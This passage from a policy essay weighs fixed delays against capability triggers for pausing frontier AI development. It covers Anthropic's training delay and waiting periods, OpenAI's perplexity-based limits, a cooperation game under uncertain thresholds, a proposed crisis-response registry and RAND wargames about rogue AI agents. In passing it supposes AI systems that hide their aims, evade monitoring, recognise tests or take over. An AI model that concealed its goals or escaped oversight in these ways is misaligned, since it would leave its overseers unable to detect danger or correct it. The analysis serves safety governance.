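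These halts are good evidence that companies can stop despite competition. But they followed incidents that had become public, when lawmakers were already pressing the companies to slow down. A system that hid its aims would give nobody such an obvious reason to stop, and a rising test score might not either. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. The government seemed unlikely to require more than that, since President Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

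### Triggers and fixed delays

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced or proposed further steps. Some are triggers that depend on a sign of danger or on proof of safety, while others are fixed delays that last for a set time whatever anyone observes.

| Measure | What starts it | What happens | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | The company's decision to raise its own standards | Training of the next model starts at least six weeks late | Fixed delay, which the company can extend |
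| Anthropic's 14-day wait | A new model that advances the frontier | The company does not use it for capabilities research for 14 days | Fixed delay |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | A new model with much greater capabilities | The same restriction for 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen | Fixed delay, with room for a trigger |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | A model reaches an agreed capability level | Companies go no further until they can show adequate safeguards | Trigger |

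The delay was to pretraining, the first main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that Anthropic moved the start from November to January because it had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time. No incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic would postpone training further if necessary.

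The great advantage of a fixed delay over a trigger is that nobody has to recognise a warning sign or agree on what it means. Someone still has to decide which models "advance the frontier", but that is easier to judge than whether a model is dangerous. The disadvantage is that the delay is the same length whether the new model is harmless or about to escape.

### What the delays would buy

The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days, mainly because research continues during the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The project thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

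The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to each successive model. The first two columns of estimates in the table are Lifland's medians, and the last is from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
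|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress. Lifland also made the generous assumption that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

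The delays do not simply add up, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström imagines six more generations of Anthropic's models before AI becomes dangerously capable. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, more than twice the 37 days in the table. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers even 84 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows down slightly when the only safe thing to do is stop.

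Amodei had written in an earlier essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year, and less than a quarter of the eighteen months a law might take in the earlier example. A wait of 60 to 90 days would also leave little time for outside checks. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report appeared 112 days after the date of the models it covered.

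The value of a delay also depends on what the company does with the time. Anthropic wanted the six weeks mainly to improve its security and the alignment of its next model. If the extra work stops somebody from stealing that model, it will have been worth far more than 2–3 days of slower progress. Lifland also sees some value in the 14-day wait as practice.

### OpenAI's yardstick and Anthropic's reply

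A trigger needs a measurement that everyone accepts. OpenAI proposes "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and a requirement that companies show their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each capability threshold (quoted by Downes, 2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*). Downes thinks this amounts to having no limits, because a limit that evolves can always evolve upwards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, puts more weight on the safeguard requirement.

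According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), the limits could depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it in November. Companies usually report its logarithm, called the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives some of OpenAI's figures from tests on its private computer code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99. Assuming the usual natural logarithm, that is a perplexity of 2.7, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between 2.7 equally likely continuations. Models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss had fallen to about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would not cross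 a first limit until their ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. That milestone could be hard to reach, since AISI has found that models are becoming harder to monitor.

Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures. He objected that each company tests its models on its own code, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI is not the same as 0.8 at Anthropic. He also argued that if companies agreed to cap pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains a model by rewarding good results, and he thinks this might be more dangerous. For example, a trigger based on loss would have missed the difference between two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. They have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

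An independent body could answer the first objection by testing every company's models on the same secret text. The second is harder, because it would also apply to a shared test. Kaplan also suggested placing outside evaluators in the companies, while the OpenAI proposals named no outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief.

### Why companies avoid firm triggers

Mengesha attributes this reluctance to economic incentives. A company that slows down or pays for standby measures bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Companies therefore do less than would be best for society, even if their managers care about safety. They also gain from not saying what they would do, because they keep their bargaining power with regulators and rivals, and their managers remain free to decide when the time comes. A written trigger is useful because it takes that freedom away.

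False alarms make the problem worse, because when a trigger fires and nothing bad happens, people press the company to relax its standards. Keeping the indicators up to date also takes money and specialist staff. Without these resources, monitoring declines into occasional check-ins that give no early warning.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Uncertainty about the danger threshold can also destroy cooperation. Mengesha cites experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, published in 2014, on collective action to avoid a climate tipping point. When players did not know the threshold, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and would all have preferred to cooperate.

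In an invented example, ten companies each decide how much to spend on precautions. They prevent a disaster if their total spending reaches a threshold. Otherwise, each company loses 30.

Suppose the companies all know that the threshold is 100, and each plans to spend 10. A company that cuts its spending to 9 saves 1 but causes the disaster and loses 30. So as long as it expects the others to spend 10, it does better by spending 10 too.

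Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere between 50 and 150, with equal probability. The companies could make themselves completely safe by spending 15 each. But a company that spends 14 saves 1 and raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, an average loss of 0.3 (1% of 30). Every company has the same incentive to cut, and the incentive remains as the total falls. They end up spending nothing, and each loses 30 instead of spending 15 to be safe.

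If the threshold lies somewhere in a range of width *w*, then spending one unit less raises the chance of disaster by 1/*w*. A company gains by cutting when

30/*w* < 1, or *w* > 30

Better knowledge can therefore affect cooperation suddenly. Narrowing the range from 100 to 40 changes nothing, but narrowing it from 40 to 20 makes cooperation worthwhile. For loss of control, the range is almost certainly still too wide for cooperation to be worthwhile for AI companies. Somani and colleagues found no agreement even on when an incident should count as an emergency.

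The experiments were climate games played for small stakes. Real companies can talk to each other, hire inspectors and lobby for laws, which may help them cooperate. But they could also have to give up a lead worth billions, so they may be more tempted than the players were to do less than their share.

### A registry of promises

Even with a known threshold, a company that expects the others to spend nothing has no reason to spend its own 10. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to change that expectation. A public authority would keep a library of possible crises. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of power and water systems, and government agencies would each file plans for these crises, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside.

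The authority would then compare the plans. It might find that each looks sensible alone but that together they leave everyone waiting for someone else. For example, a cloud provider might plan to cut off a rogue model when the AI company asks it to, while the company plans to wait for instructions from the government, and the government expects the cloud provider to act first. Some of this information would be sensitive, so Mengesha suggests publishing the scenarios and restricting access to the plans.

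A company with a good plan could receive lighter regulation, access to public computing power or government contracts. Companies could also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. In the invented game, a large enough bond would restore the incentive to cooperate, because a company would know exactly when it would lose its money even though nobody knows where the disaster begins.

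International health rules are a partial precedent because they require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time, but Mengesha notes that countries' ability to carry out the rules lags behind their promises. The registry could have the same weakness. Organisations might file impressive plans that they were unable or unwilling to carry out, officials might mistake filing for preparation, and companies might lobby to keep awkward scenarios out of the library. A basic version would need only some scenarios, willing participants, regular exercises and a body to review the plans, but the first to volunteer would probably be those most likely to act without it.

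### What players did in RAND's exercises

RAND has tested how people might respond once a crisis has begun. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of "Robot Insurgency", a scenario from the "Day After AGI" exercises. The scenario begins after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later, investigators confirm that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control, which are spreading around the world and taking over factories.

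The players wanted to act, but their preferred response depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build an international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Work quickly with China to lock down networks |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so a government that misread the first sign could make the right response much harder a week later. The players did find some steps that would help regardless of who was responsible, which an RDM analyst would call robust. These included isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

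In all four runs, the players also wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but they doubted that the government could. They did not know which systems were vulnerable, and they would have needed help from the companies, some of them foreign, that made and ran those systems. When they learned that the attacker was an AI, every group wanted to strike back but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. The players concluded that the country had not developed a plan for such a crisis or the means to carry one out.

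Players in these games were generally willing to act, and the main obstacles were attribution and preparation. That is a strong reason to test shutdown procedures in advance, but weaker evidence of how a real government would behave. RAND counted only 17 current or former officials among the 50 players, 11 of them in the same run, and each session lasted only two hours.

The story also began with 26 deaths. Most triggers proposed for AI would be crossed much earlier, on a test score or a pattern of minor incidents, before anyone had been hurt. The exercises do not show whether officials would accept large economic costs at that stage, and an adaptive plan depends on those decisions.

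### Tighten on a sign, or loosen on evidence

If people may not act on a trigger, what happens by default matters a great deal. Under an if-then commitment, AI development continues until somebody shows that there is a problem. Some researchers want to reverse this by starting with restrictions, which governments would loosen when somebody shows that doing so is safe.

Toby Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause because a pause suggests that work will resume when the time is up, whereas a moratorium lasts until society decides there is a compelling case for ending it. He thinks that anyone who imposes a large risk on strangers should have to show that it is acceptable, and that Silicon Valley should not make the decision for everyone else. Even a 1% chance of human extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. Ord has not settled on where to draw the line, which could be a ceiling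 on capability, a limit on how much AI may improve each year, or a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI-run research.

Lifland also wants to restrict first. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without falling behind. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Paul Christiano now wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, and thinks AI systems could take over within 6–12 months. If that is right, there is very little time to wait for a sign and respond.

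Supporters of if-then commitments worry about the harm done by restrictions that turn out to be unnecessary. Amodei expects AI to bring great advances in medicine and to reduce poverty, and a long halt would delay them. It might also let authoritarian states take the lead. Ord accepts that a moratorium could also provoke a backlash, or that companies could stockpile chips and wait just below the limit, ready to race as soon as it was lifted. Governments could reduce that danger by restricting the few firms that make chipmaking equipment. A moratorium could also become easier to maintain over time, as investors stopped betting that it would end.

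In 5% of the 1,000 imagined years used earlier to test signposts, people begin to lose control of AI, and a signpost detects 80% of those cases. If officials respond to every alarm and the response always works, the plan misses one case in five, which leaves a 1% chance of disaster each year. If they respond to only half the alarms, the plan stops just 40% of cases, and the chance rises to 3%. Leaving aside the cost of false alarms, restricting first, with a restriction that always worked, would then be worth up to 3% of the harm each year, three times as much as if officials were reliable.

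Those who prefer to wait for a sign can fairly reply that restrictions need political will too. If rivals ignored them so often that only half of the real cases were prevented, compared with 40% under waiting, the advantage of restrictions would shrink to 0.5% of the harm each year (a tenth of 5%). Many governments would consider that too little for the benefits they gave up.

Restricting first also requires reliable measurements. Somebody would have to decide when the evidence was good enough to loosen the rules, and that evidence would probably include tests that some models can recognise as tests. A strict government might never be satisfied, while a lenient one might accept good test results that meant very little.

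Amodei's proposed wait could combine the two defaults. As it stands, a company may use its new model for research after 60 to 90 days unless the agency extends the wait. If the law instead kept the restriction in place until an outside evaluator approved the model, a late or inconclusive review would prolong the wait. Companies would then have a strong reason to give evaluators the access they needed, but also to look for lenient evaluators.
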